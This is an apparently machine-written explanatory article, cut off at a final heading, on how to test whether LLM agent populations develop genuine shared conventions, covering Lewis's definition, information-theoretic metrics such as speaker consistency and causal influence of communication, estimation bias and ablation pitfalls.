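# Measuring whether populations of language model agents develop real shared conventions

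## What would count as a real shared convention among language model agents?

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop. On each pass, the model reads messages or observations, draws on some stored memory and picks an action, such as searching the web, writing a line of code or sending a message. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a dataset from the agents-only social network Moltbook, divides this cycle into perception, planning, memory and action. Early agents mostly worked alone for one user, but *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid shift to networked agents that interact in large numbers.

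When many language model agents write to one another, they greet, agree, name things and pick up each other's phrases, as people do in conversation. The models learned to write from human text, much of it conversation, so they would produce such exchanges even if the exchanges had no effect.

Agents can exchange many messages with little effect on their performance or behavior. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, had groups of five identical agents estimate hidden mathematical functions from a handful of test points. In some runs, the agents also had a message board but were not told to use it. Several of the 13 models posted on it, but only three clearly scored better for having it. The score of Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect, with about 29 messages per run. OpenAI's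 GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run but gained only 0.104. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents on Moltbook interacted a great deal but barely adapted to one another.

To call what such a population shares a convention is to claim more than that its members communicate.

### Lewis's definition

Most philosophical work on the subject starts from David Lewis's 1969 book on convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out clause by clause. Lewis begins with coordination problems, situations in which people can match their actions in several ways to everyone's benefit. For example, two friends want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and don't mind which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, so there are two equally good solutions. If the friends have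 always met at Luigi's, each expects the other to be there and so has a reason to go.

A convention, for Lewis, is an arbitrary solution of this kind that keeps itself going. A regularity in some recurring situation qualifies when

- everyone follows it;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants full conformity, as long as all but one at most already conform;
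- some rival regularity, incompatible with the actual one, would have earned the same support had people been following that instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on upwards.

The last clause rules out regularities such as sleeping, which has no substitute, but allows driving on the right. The clauses about expectation and preference explain why the pattern persists. Drivers keep right because other drivers do, and would keep left if the others did. An experimenter can test agents for the same dependence by changing what an agent has seen the others do. An agent that follows a convention should then change its own choice, while one with a fixed habit will not.

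Critics have disputed nearly every part of the definition, and two of their objections make it easier to apply to software. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common knowledge condition, which would be very hard to establish for a language model. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because a convention can be arbitrary without anyone realizing it. If Burge is right, researchers need to show only that workable alternatives existed, not that a model considered them. Even if both objections are accepted, the definition remains demanding, since it requires a coordination problem, at least two workable solutions, mutual expectation, and persistence because of that expectation.

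The best-known experiments on LLM populations, reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), used a naming game, which rewards randomly paired agents for choosing the same name. The paper defines conventions as "unwritten, arbitrary patterns of behavior that are collectively shared by a group". Like Lewis's definition, this requires the pattern to be arbitrary and shared, but it doesn't require agents to expect each other to conform, which is how Lewis explains why conventions last. A population of identical models that all happened to favor one of two equally good names would meet this definition even if no agent took any account of another.

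Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) bring expectation back into the definition in their later *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They define a convention as the outcome everyone expects when two or more equivalent actions are available, and they acknowledge that definitions in the field differ. It is less clear whom the agents have expectations about, because the prompt describes a game with one partner and does not mention a population. When the three researchers asked a range of models whether they faced a single player or a population, every answer was a single player. So an agent in this game may expect its partner to choose a certain name, but it has no belief about what "everyone" does. This matters less than it might seem, because the agent actually plays with a series of different agents, and in adjusting to them it adjusts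 to a sample of the population.

### Information, and whether anyone uses it

To show that a population has developed a convention in its messages, a researcher must establish that the messages carry information, that the receivers use it, and that the shared pattern arose from interaction between the agents. The first two conditions are easiest to see in a simple example.

Food is at one of two sites, north or south, with equal probability. A scout sees which site has the food and sends a one-word message that names the right site 90% of the time. A forager receives the word and chooses a site to visit.

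Entropy measures the uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone has said anything:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For two equally likely sites it comes to exactly 1 bit. Once the scout has said "north", the probabilities become 0.9 for north and 0.1 for south, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(0.9) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Mutual information is the reduction, that is, how much knowing one variable lowers the uncertainty about another:

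I(site; word) = H(site) − H(site | word) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

With natural logarithms in place of base 2, the same quantity comes out in nats, and 0.53 bits is about 0.37 nats.

Experimenters usually work from counts, and for that an equivalent form is handier:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

If word and site were independent, each of the four combinations would occur 25% of the time. With this scout, the two correct combinations occur 45% of the time each and the two wrong ones 5% each, and the sum again gives 0.53 bits.

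A scout that is always right conveys 1 bit, and one that guesses conveys nothing. A scout that is right only 10% of the time still conveys 0.53 bits, because a forager that had learned the scout is usually wrong could go to the other site. Mutual information measures how much two things depend on each other, not whether the scout is honest or what its words mean in English.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, define the two terms that most later work uses. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. The scout meets this definition, with a dependence of 0.53 bits, but the definition doesn't refer to a receiver. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would with the message blanked out. Lowe and colleagues call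 both definitions very loose because most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree. It is therefore more useful to measure how much signaling or listening there is than to check whether there is any.

Now suppose the forager always goes north, whatever it hears. The scout's word is exactly as informative as before, and nobody heeds it. The forager finds food half the time, as it would with no scout at all. Other pairings go wrong in other ways:

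| Scout | Forager | I(site; word) | I(word; trip) | Positive listening | Finds food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Goes where the word directs | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | Yes | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time | Always goes north | 0.53 bits | 0 | No | 50% |
| Speaks at random | Goes where the word directs | 0 | 1 bit | Yes | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time | Sees the food itself and ignores the word | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | No | 100% |

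The forager in the bottom row is the most likely to fool an observer. The scout's word has no influence on it, but both agents are responding to the food, so its trips match the word nine times in ten. An observer with only a log of words and trips could easily infer considerable influence. To test for influence, someone has to change the word while leaving the food where it is, and see whether the forager still goes to the same place.

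Communication and convention can also occur separately. Lowe and colleagues point out that agents may coordinate through a learned convention without sending each other anything useful. For example, a scout and a forager may always meet at the north site, whatever messages they send. If the scout instead says "north" and the forager goes north, they have communicated, but they did not establish the meaning of "north" themselves.

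### Where the pattern came from

This last difficulty hardly arose for older artificial agents. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) traces research on invented signals back to a game of Lewis's, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. The agents in such studies develop their signals through interaction, without a pre-programmed code, whereas language models are already fluent before they interact. Lewis's definition of convention cannot show whether a population developed its own, because it concerns what sustains a regularity and leaves open how it began. English counts as a convention under this definition however an agent acquired it. Deciding whether a convention is the population's own therefore requires knowing how the shared pattern arose, since it could have arisen in several other ways.

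Agents can agree without forming a convention if they have a shared prior, a tendency they have in common before they interact because they run on the same or similar models, training data or instructions. They may agree on a name just as two copies of a calculator agree on a sum. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a subtler possibility, that models have read about coordination games and may reproduce the reported results, including that players converge. From outside, this would look the same as a convention forming.

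Agents can also appear to share a convention because they are imitating a familiar genre. A model trained on forum threads can write one in which the participants welcome newcomers, build on each other's points and announce a consensus. The thread will be convincing even if no participant acts differently afterwards.

A common instruction can also make agents behave alike without a shared convention. Agents on Moltbook follow a file called SKILL.md, which contains the platform's suggestions, and a "heartbeat" schedule that wakes them every four hours or more. Similar posts at similar times may come from the file.

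Finally, a person may have written the posts or prompted them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, treated irregular posting times as a sign of human prompting and found that, among accounts with enough posts to classify, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 15.3% looked autonomous. Timing is indirect evidence. More directly, about 17,000 human accounts operated the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents.

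Comparing agents before and after they talk does not distinguish these histories from a real one. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of a model short private briefs about dividing a public budget, had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds, and measured how far their answers to an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire moved. In two scenarios, the answers moved about 0.92 and 0.91 points more, summed over five traits, than those of copies that had the briefs but no conversation. Copies that wrote alone, using the same number of model calls, moved 0.69 and 0.71 points more than the copies with briefs only. Writing alone thus reproduced about three quarters of the shift, and the difference between talking and writing alone could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and p = 0.39). Drift on a questionnaire is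 not a convention, but a study of shared names or phrases needs the same writing-alone control. Zheng and colleagues also treat each interacting group as one observation, because its members share a history and so are not independent.

Agents' initial accuracy can also help show whether a convention came from their interaction or from their similarity. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described a figure, the other picked it from a grid, both then saw the right answer, and they alternated roles. Accuracy rose from 56% in the first block of ten figures to 99% by the fourth. Jones and colleagues attribute the shared descriptions to the interaction, because the partners would have done well from the start if similarity had been enough.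 Similarity probably still helped, since GPT-5 paired with a human received the same feedback but improved only from 54% to about 70% by the fifth block. A shared prior and a history of interaction can both contribute to one convention, and an experimenter may have to estimate how much each contributed.

Running the same population many times from scratch tests whether it could have settled on a different convention. *Measuring Conventionality* (O'Connor, 2020) argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees and proposes an information-theoretic measure of how far a solution could have been different. For agents, a simple version is the entropy of the winning name across runs. This is 3.32 bits if each of ten names wins a tenth of the runs, but 0.08 bits if one name wins 99% of them and a single competitor wins the rest. Agents in the second case may coordinate perfectly, but their interactions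 did little to determine which name won.

Wording can also be evidence of a convention if agents could not easily have produced it on their own. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compared what agents wrote on a public wiki with what was already on the page. Agents that saw only the lower-case "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time, which De Marzo and colleagues attributed to the model's own tendencies. This happened less often with labels coined on the wiki. Agents that saw only "#4", for the fourth round of a task, wrote the competing "R4" 5% of the time. Even "R4" is an abbreviation that an agent might produce on its own, so a more unusual label would be better evidence.

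Copying of this kind is a product of interaction, but whether it is a convention in Lewis's sense depends on why the agent copies. It may write "#4" because it expects its readers to use "#4", or merely because "#4" is the text in front of it. An experimenter could distinguish these reasons by showing an agent a page full of "#4" along with good evidence that the next reader uses "R4".

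## Do the messages say anything about what the sender knows or will do?

Researchers who study invented signals often use context independence to measure how much information messages carry about what the sender has seen, and speaker consistency to measure how much they carry about what the sender will do next. Both are measures of positive signaling, so they can be high even if the messages don't affect the agents that receive them.

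### Speaker consistency

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own later action. Lowe and colleagues calculate it as

SC = Σ p(a, m) ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

where p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends message m and then takes action a, and the sum runs over all pairs. With two equally likely actions, it ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

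Speaker consistency detects only messages about the sender's own actions. A scout that reports where the food is and then always stays at home scores 0, because its behavior never varies, even though a forager could use its report to find the food.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original version, a score from 0 to 1. Half of the score reflects how well each message predicts the action, and the other half how well each action predicts the message. An agent that always sends the same message gets the full score on the second half because its message is perfectly predictable, while the mutual information version gives the same agent 0.

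### Context independence

Context independence asks whether each concept in a task has its own symbol. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018) proposed it in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*. For each concept c, such as "red" or "two", they find the symbol m꜀ that most strongly indicates it, meaning the one for which p(c | m) is highest. The score is then

CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(m꜀ | c) · p(c | m꜀)

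where |C| is the number of concepts. A concept scores 1 only if the sender always uses that symbol for it and never uses the symbol for anything else.

In the experiment by Bogin and colleagues, a speaker had to tell a listener which objects to collect in a small grid world, using symbols that had no meaning at the start. One pair developed a code in which "7, 6" meant one yellow object, "7, 3" three yellow objects and "2, 3" three red ones. Most of the code followed this pattern, but the message for three gray objects was just "1". The code scored 0.74, while speakers that chose symbols at random scored 0.01 to 0.03.

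Informative messages can score low on context independence. Bogin and colleagues tested a speaker that used a fixed, random sequence of symbols for each task, so that "one red" and "two red" had nothing in common. Listeners learned this code well enough to complete several kinds of task virtually every time, yet it scored only 0.09 to 0.17. Synonyms lower the score too. If a scout says "north" half the time and "up" half the time when the food is in the north, and always says "south" otherwise, its words convey a full bit. But "north" and "up" each cover only half the cases where the food is in the north, so the score is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. This makes context independence a poor fit for language model agents, which can say the same thing in many ways.

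### Why low message entropy shows nothing by itself

Many studies also report the entropy of an agent's messages, but low entropy doesn't show that the messages convey anything. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, lists ten such studies and takes low entropy as a sign of a communication protocol, because the speaker consistently uses the same message for a given input. A scout that says "north" whatever it sees also does this, so its messages have an entropy of 0 but convey nothing about what it sees.

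Another way to write speaker consistency makes the problem clearer:

SC = H(message) − H(message | action)

Message entropy, the first term, sets an upper limit on how much the messages can convey, so very low entropy is, if anything, a bad sign. But high entropy isn't evidence of communication, because with two equally likely sites, a scout that always reports the right site and a scout that guesses at random both have a message entropy of 1 bit.

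Peters and colleagues describe a better way to use entropy, which is to combine two conditional entropies. The first, the uncertainty about the message given the input, is low if the sender describes each input consistently. The second, the uncertainty about the input given the message, is low if each message corresponds to one input. For the scout that always says "north", the first is zero, but the second is as high as possible because the message is the same for every input.

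### Informative messages that did nothing

Lowe and colleagues showed in 2019 that agents can do well on all three metrics without communicating. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward, to train pairs of small neural networks to play matrix games. In these games, both agents choose an action at the same time, and a table gives each agent's payoff for every combination of choices. The agents had different payoffs, so their interests overlapped only in part.

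At the start of each round, both agents saw both sets of payoffs. One agent, picked at random, sent a message, the other replied, and then both acted. Sending a message carried no penalty, and the messages had no built-in meaning. The agents had 2, 4 or 8 possible actions, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages respectively. They had no memory of earlier rounds.

When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In games where they had some interests in common, each settled on a single action, so they had no choice of action to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, to make the other agent's choice harder to predict. The messages became informative, with speaker consistency reaching 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54 nats in the three sizes of game. The 0.20 nats in the smallest game is as much information as a forecast that picks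 correctly between two equally likely actions about 81% of the time. Context independence was also higher than for random messages (0.41 against 0.14 in the smallest game), and message entropy was lower (1.12 against 1.39 nats).

To test whether the agents were using this information, the researchers trained new pairs under altered conditions. The table gives the resulting speaker consistency in nats.

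| Condition during training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages replace the real ones before anyone reads them | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second row, no message could affect any agent at any point in training, yet speaker consistency stayed about the same. The agents' rewards also barely changed. In the smallest game, they averaged 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with unscrambled ones.

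This result comes from how the agents were built. Each had one network that processed the payoffs, followed by two linear output layers, one for the action and one for the message. A linear layer can only separate situations with straight boundaries, so for the agent to choose good actions, the network had to place situations that called for different actions in different regions of its internal representation. The message layer drew its own boundaries through the same representation, so it tended to give those situations different messages too. As the third row shows, this happened even when the message layer had random, untrained weights.

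With separate networks, the link between message and action mostly disappeared. About a quarter of it remained in the four-action game, although Lowe and colleagues say it disappeared completely. One possible reason is that both networks still took the same payoffs as input, so a message that varied with the payoffs could also partly match the action.

The agents didn't use messages that predicted each other's actions, probably because the payoffs already gave them enough information. When the researchers trained another network to predict an agent's action, it did nearly as well without the message as with it. When they altered the messages directly, the receiver's choice stayed the same in the vast majority of games. The pattern in speaker consistency recurred with a different learning algorithm and agents that remembered the previous five rounds.

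### Does the same apply to language models?

Lowe and colleagues conjecture that this could happen whenever messages and actions share layers of a network, though they don't claim it will be common. The agents in Jaques and colleagues' study also had this design, with one network and two outputs. Agents that were rewarded for influencing others had higher speaker consistency than those that weren't. Because both groups had the same design, comparing them is more informative than looking at either score alone.

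A language model agent also uses one network to talk and act. It may write "I'll take B" and later output "B", both times by predicting what comes next in the text it is working from. If the model is already likely to choose B, its message could easily reflect that, whether or not the message is useful. The analogy is reasonable but still a conjecture, because the experiments used small networks trained from scratch on one kind of game and, unlike them, a language model has no separate output layer for messages.

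Language models can also show speaker consistency for two reasons that didn't apply to those agents. An agent's own message normally stays in its context, so it may choose B because the context includes its statement that it would. It has also learned from human text, in which people often do what they say they will. Neither reason depends on another agent receiving the message. If an agent sends one message and acts before any reply arrives, its speaker consistency in that round would be the same if the message had never been delivered.

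An experimenter could adapt the controls to test these explanations:

- Delete the agent's message from its context before it acts. If the message then predicts the action less well, the agent was partly following its own announcement.
- Have a different model choose the action from the same observations, without seeing the message. Any remaining link must come from the observations or from a shared prior.
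- Over many rounds, deliver random messages in place of the real ones. If speaker consistency doesn't change, it didn't depend on what the receivers learned from the messages.

### How small samples create information

Speaker consistency can also look high because there are too few rounds, since small samples tend to underestimate entropy. For example, if you estimate the entropy of a fair coin from two flips, the estimate is 0 bits when the flips match and 1 bit when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true value is 1 bit.

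Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives what this does to mutual information. With N independent observations and k possible outcomes, the entropy estimate is too low by about (k − 1)/2N nats. Mutual information is

H(message) + H(action) − H(message, action)

With M messages and A actions, the last term has MA possible outcomes, so it has the largest error. Because it is subtracted, the result comes out too high:

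bias ≈ [ (MA − 1) − (M − 1) − (A − 1) ] / 2N = (M − 1)(A − 1) / 2N

With 10 messages, 8 actions and 50 rounds, the bias is 9 × 7/100 = 0.63 nats. An agent whose messages were unrelated to its actions would therefore appear more consistent than any normally trained agent in the matrix games. The formula is only approximate for so few rounds, which can cover at most 50 of the 80 combinations of message and action. If all 80 are equally likely, the exact average bias is slightly higher, about 0.68 nats. Reducing the bias below 0.01 nats would take more than 3,000 rounds.

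A random-message baseline shows how much information the calculation finds by chance. The experimenter replaces the messages with random ones, keeps the number of rounds the same and repeats the calculation. In the matrix games, Lowe and colleagues measured 0.001, 0.008 and 0.016 nats for random messages over 1,000 test games per training run. The formula predicts about 0.002, 0.008 and 0.032. The value for the largest game is half the prediction, perhaps because the agents rarely used some of their eight actions. All three values are far below the 0.20 to 0.54 nats measured for the real messages, so the real messages did predict actions. The baseline could not show that the messages were useless; that required the experiments with scrambled messages and separate networks.

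Shuffling gives a similar null test for existing data. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of how brain cells respond to electrical rhythms, shuffled its data 100 times and used the average information in the shuffled sets as its estimate of the bias. It counted a cell as informative only if the real value was higher than every shuffled one. Chance alone would produce this result about 1% of the time for a single comparison.

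Shuffling is less reliable for agents with memory, because their rounds are not independent. Suppose an agent gradually changes both its wording and its favorite action over a run, for unrelated reasons. Its early words will coincide with its early actions, but shuffling destroys this pattern, so the real data will look significant. A better baseline in this case pairs the messages from one run with the actions from another, round by round, which preserves any drift the runs share.

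More categories make the bias worse. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* that estimates of what two neurons jointly convey are more inflated than estimates for each alone, and the same would hold for groups of agents. Free text is an extreme case. If an agent writes 50 different sentences in 50 rounds, each sentence occurs with only one action and so seems to predict it perfectly. The estimate then equals the full entropy of the actions, up to 2.08 nats for eight actions, and shuffling gives the same number. Sorting the sentences into a few categories, such as by which option they recommend, makes the measure usable again, provided the experimenter chooses the categories without looking at the actions.

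## Do the messages change what the receiver does?

Positive listening is harder to measure than positive signaling, because it depends on what the receiver would have done if the message had been different. When Lowe and colleagues reviewed the metrics in use in 2019, they found only one designed to measure listening, and it had serious flaws.

### Instantaneous coordination

Instantaneous coordination, a metric from Jaques and colleagues, uses the same formula as speaker consistency but pairs one agent's message with another agent's next action. The experimenter counts how often each message comes before each action across all rounds, then calculates the mutual information between messages and actions.

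Adding up the counts across situations can hide a message's strong influence on the receiver. Suppose a scout picks the north or south site at random and announces it. When food is plentiful, the forager joins the scout. When food is scarce, the forager goes to the other site to avoid competing. The two situations are equally common.

| Situation | After "north" | After "south" | I(word; trip) |
|---|---|---|---|
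| Food plentiful | Forager goes north | Forager goes south | 1 bit |
| Food scarce | Forager goes south | Forager goes north | 1 bit |
| Both pooled | North half the time | North half the time | 0 bits |

The forager's choice always depends on the word, but instantaneous coordination is 0. If food were plentiful 75% of the time, the pooled value would rise only to 0.19 bits.

Lowe and colleagues give a similar example from their matrix games with random payoffs. One agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other makes the best reply, which depends on the payoffs as well as the announcement. Over many rounds, each announcement is followed by each reply equally often, so the measure's expected value is 0.

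Pooled counts can also suggest influence where there is none. The forager that sees the food for itself still makes trips that match the scout's word nine times in ten. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, relied on such counts for two agents that had to reach different goals on a small grid. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1, and they took this difference as evidence that the messages influenced it. But both agents could see the whole grid, so the positions of the goals may have affected both the message and the move. The statistical dependence between message and move was also weak, at about 0.02 bits if the two messages were equally common.

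### Causal influence of communication

An experimenter can avoid both errors by holding the situation fixed and changing only the message. This is the idea behind the causal influence of communication (CIC), which Lowe and colleagues calculate as follows:

1. Fix a situation, including everything else that could affect the receiver's action.
2. Give the receiver each possible message in turn and record how likely it is to take each action.
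3. Weight each message by how likely the sender is to send it in that situation.
4. Calculate the mutual information between message and action from these probabilities.
5. Repeat this for many situations and average the results.

For a single situation s, the calculation is

CIC(s) = Σ p(m | s) Σ p(a | s, m) ln [ p(a | s, m) / p(a | s) ]

where the first sum runs over messages and the second over actions, and p(a | s) is the receiver's probability of taking action a, averaged over the messages the sender might send. The forager that sometimes joins the scout and sometimes avoids it now gets 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, in both situations. The forager that sees the food itself gets 0, because changing the word doesn't change its trip.

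If the receiver has a memory, the experimenter must also restore it to the same state before trying each message. Jaques and colleagues therefore fixed both what their agents could see and the agents' internal state.

Lowe and colleagues measured CIC over 1,000 test games of each size. The fifth column subtracts the reported minimum from the average.

| Actions | Messages | Reported minimum | Average CIC | Difference | Games within 2% of the minimum |
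|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The published values seem to include an added constant of ln M, where M is the number of possible messages, which would make messages look more influential than they are. The formula gives 0 when messages have no effect, but the reported minimum is ln M. The reported average of 1.408 nats is also above the limit for mutual information with two actions, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Dividing by each message's probability once too often, with all messages weighted equally, would add exactly ln M.

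With the constant removed, the average influence is at most 0.022 nats, compared with a speaker consistency of 0.20 to 0.54 nats in the same kinds of game. A value within 2% of the minimum corresponds to an influence of less than about 0.03 to 0.05 nats, depending on the size of the game. The messages may still have mattered occasionally, because the 10.7% of the smallest games that fell outside this range could have had an average influence of up to about 0.2 nats.

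### Senders that nearly always say the same thing

Weighting messages by how often the sender uses them can make an attentive receiver look inattentive. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, imagine a sender that almost always says "u" and a receiver that repeats whatever it hears. If the sender says "u" 99% of the time and "v" otherwise, the mutual information between message and reply is only 0.08 bits, even though the message fully determines the reply.

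Their alternative, Message Effect, compares the receiver's response to the actual message with its average response to messages drawn with equal probability. If "u" and "v" are equally likely, the same receiver scores 1 bit. However, messages that the sender rarely or never uses count as much as common ones, so a high score may reflect reactions that hardly ever occur. CIC is better for measuring how much a sender actually influences a receiver, while Message Effect is better for testing whether the receiver can respond at all.

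Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the measure in a game in which one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They exchange single symbols until one picks a tool, and both earn a reward if that tool is the better one for the fruit. Among agents without memory, those that could communicate chose correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for those that couldn't. In 88% of the games with communication, each agent influenced the other at least once.

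Yet the agents didn't share a language. When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced one member of a trained pair with a copy of its partner, accuracy fell to 67%, below that of agents with no communication. If both agents had been using the same code, the swap should have made no difference. Each had learned to understand its partner's code but used a different one itself. Two agents can therefore strongly influence each other without sharing a convention.

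### Training agents to influence and to listen

Jaques and colleagues used a quantity closely related to CIC as a reward. An agent earned more for a message that moved another agent's action probabilities further from their average over the messages it might have sent:

influence(m) = Σ p(a | s, m) ln [ p(a | s, m) / p(a | s) ]

This is the inner sum of the CIC formula, so averaging it over the sender's messages gives the CIC for that situation. Scoring each message separately makes it easier for the sender to learn which ones have an effect. In the example with "u" and "v", the common message scores 0.01 bits and the rare one 6.6 bits.

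They tested the influence reward with groups of five agents in two apple-collecting games. In one, agents had to clean a river before apples would grow. In the other, apples grew back more slowly if agents picked too many. In both games, agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples for most of training than agents that could send messages but had no such reward. In the river game, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, with no reward for the apples.

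Jaques and colleagues argue that an agent couldn't influence others for long by misleading them, because the receivers learned their actions only from the game's own rewards and could ignore unhelpful messages. As evidence, they report that agents more open to influence tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other game. These correlations come from 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, so some settings may have produced agents that were better at both listening and collecting apples. Jaques and colleagues also note that the result may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since a liar would lose its influence over time.

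Influence was also rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of timesteps. Instantaneous coordination was high only when the researchers restricted the analysis to those timesteps. Pooling all timesteps would have hidden this coordination, but selecting the ones where the message mattered most also makes a high value more likely.

The influence reward did not help everywhere. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) tested it in a game where a speaker and a listener each see a handwritten digit and the listener must give the sum. The agents did not learn to communicate in any of 50 runs, the same result as without the reward. Eccles and colleagues suggest this is because the message that most influences a given listener may be unrelated to the digit the speaker sees.

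Rewarding the listener for reacting to messages worked in 88% of runs, rewarding the speaker for informative messages worked in 98%, and doing both worked in all runs. Eccles and colleagues warn that most ways of reacting to messages make performance worse, especially before the speaker has developed a good code, and they don't regard listening as valuable in itself. The reward is only meant to get the agents using the channel, after which ordinary training can find a useful code.

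Their listening measure also extends CIC over time. The one-step version considers only the next action, so it would give 0 if a forager heard "north", spent one step crossing a bridge that it would have crossed anyway, and only then turned north. The multi-step version compares how likely the listener is to take each action given its full history, h, with how likely it would be given the same history without any messages, h′:

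CIC(h) = Σ p(a | h) ln [ p(a | h) / p(a | h′) ]

To estimate p(a | h′), Eccles and colleagues replace all messages to the listener's network with zeros and train the network to predict the listener's average behavior when it does receive messages. This measure captures delayed effects, but it can't show which message mattered because it removes them all at once.

Eccles and colleagues also tested how individual symbols affected the receiver. In a second game, one agent could find treasure in one of four tunnels but not reach it, and the other could reach it but not easily find it. After 100 steps, the researchers replaced the finder's messages with constant repetition of the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical successful run, the other agent reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were unaltered. This is strong evidence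 of listening, because a network that was only confused by odd input would be unlikely to head for the tunnel that the symbol stood for.

Researchers still train agents to send messages that influence the receiver. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) reports that agents without this part of the training needed almost twice as many interactions to match the full system. After such training, though, a high influence score is weak evidence that the messages are useful, because the agents have learned to raise the score. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents may exploit such metrics and recommend using more than one.

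### Why cutting the channel can mislead

A simpler test is to block trained agents' messages and see whether the agents do worse. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on this test, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input. Suppose a scout always sends the same word. During training, the forager's network adjusts to that constant input. If an experimenter then sets the input to 0, the network's later calculations change, and the forager may go to the wrong site even though the word carried no information.

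Replacing messages with random ones still gives the receiver familiar symbols, but can exaggerate how useful the real messages were. Suppose the food is in the north 80% of the time, the scout is right 90% of the time whichever site has the food, and the forager goes where the scout says.

| Condition | Finds food |
|---|---|
| Real messages | 90% |
| Random words, "north" and "south" as common as before | 64% |
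| New forager that has learned to manage without a scout | 80% |

Scrambling the words lowers performance by 26 percentage points, but having the scout raises it by only 10, because a forager with no scout would learn always to go north. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a significant drop after random replacement as confirming that communication is meaningful. Such a drop may well show that the agents were reacting to the messages, but it doesn't show how much they gained from them.

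A small drop in success when messages are removed may not show that agents use them. When Hill and colleagues set every message to 0, their agents' success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and they concluded that the agents were actively using the messages. A difference that small would need roughly 12,000 test episodes in each condition to reach conventional statistical significance. Even then, the agents could have done worse because the all-zero messages were unfamiliar input.

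Training agents from scratch without a channel, as Lowe and colleagues recommend, is a cleaner test because those agents never learn to expect messages. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) blocked communication only while the agents were choosing actions, so its test showed whether agents that had learned with a channel could still act without one. The paper states that it did not test training without communication.

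Experimenters usually don't retrain language model agents, so the nearest equivalent is to start fresh runs in which the agents have no channel and no instructions that mention one. Eichhorn and colleagues made this kind of comparison between groups with and without a message board. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tests the effect of a single message by comparing an agent's likely choices after the real message, after unrelated dummy text and after no message. The dummy text helps separate the effect of the message's content from the effect of a change in the prompt's format.

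### Why equal reward doesn't prove silence

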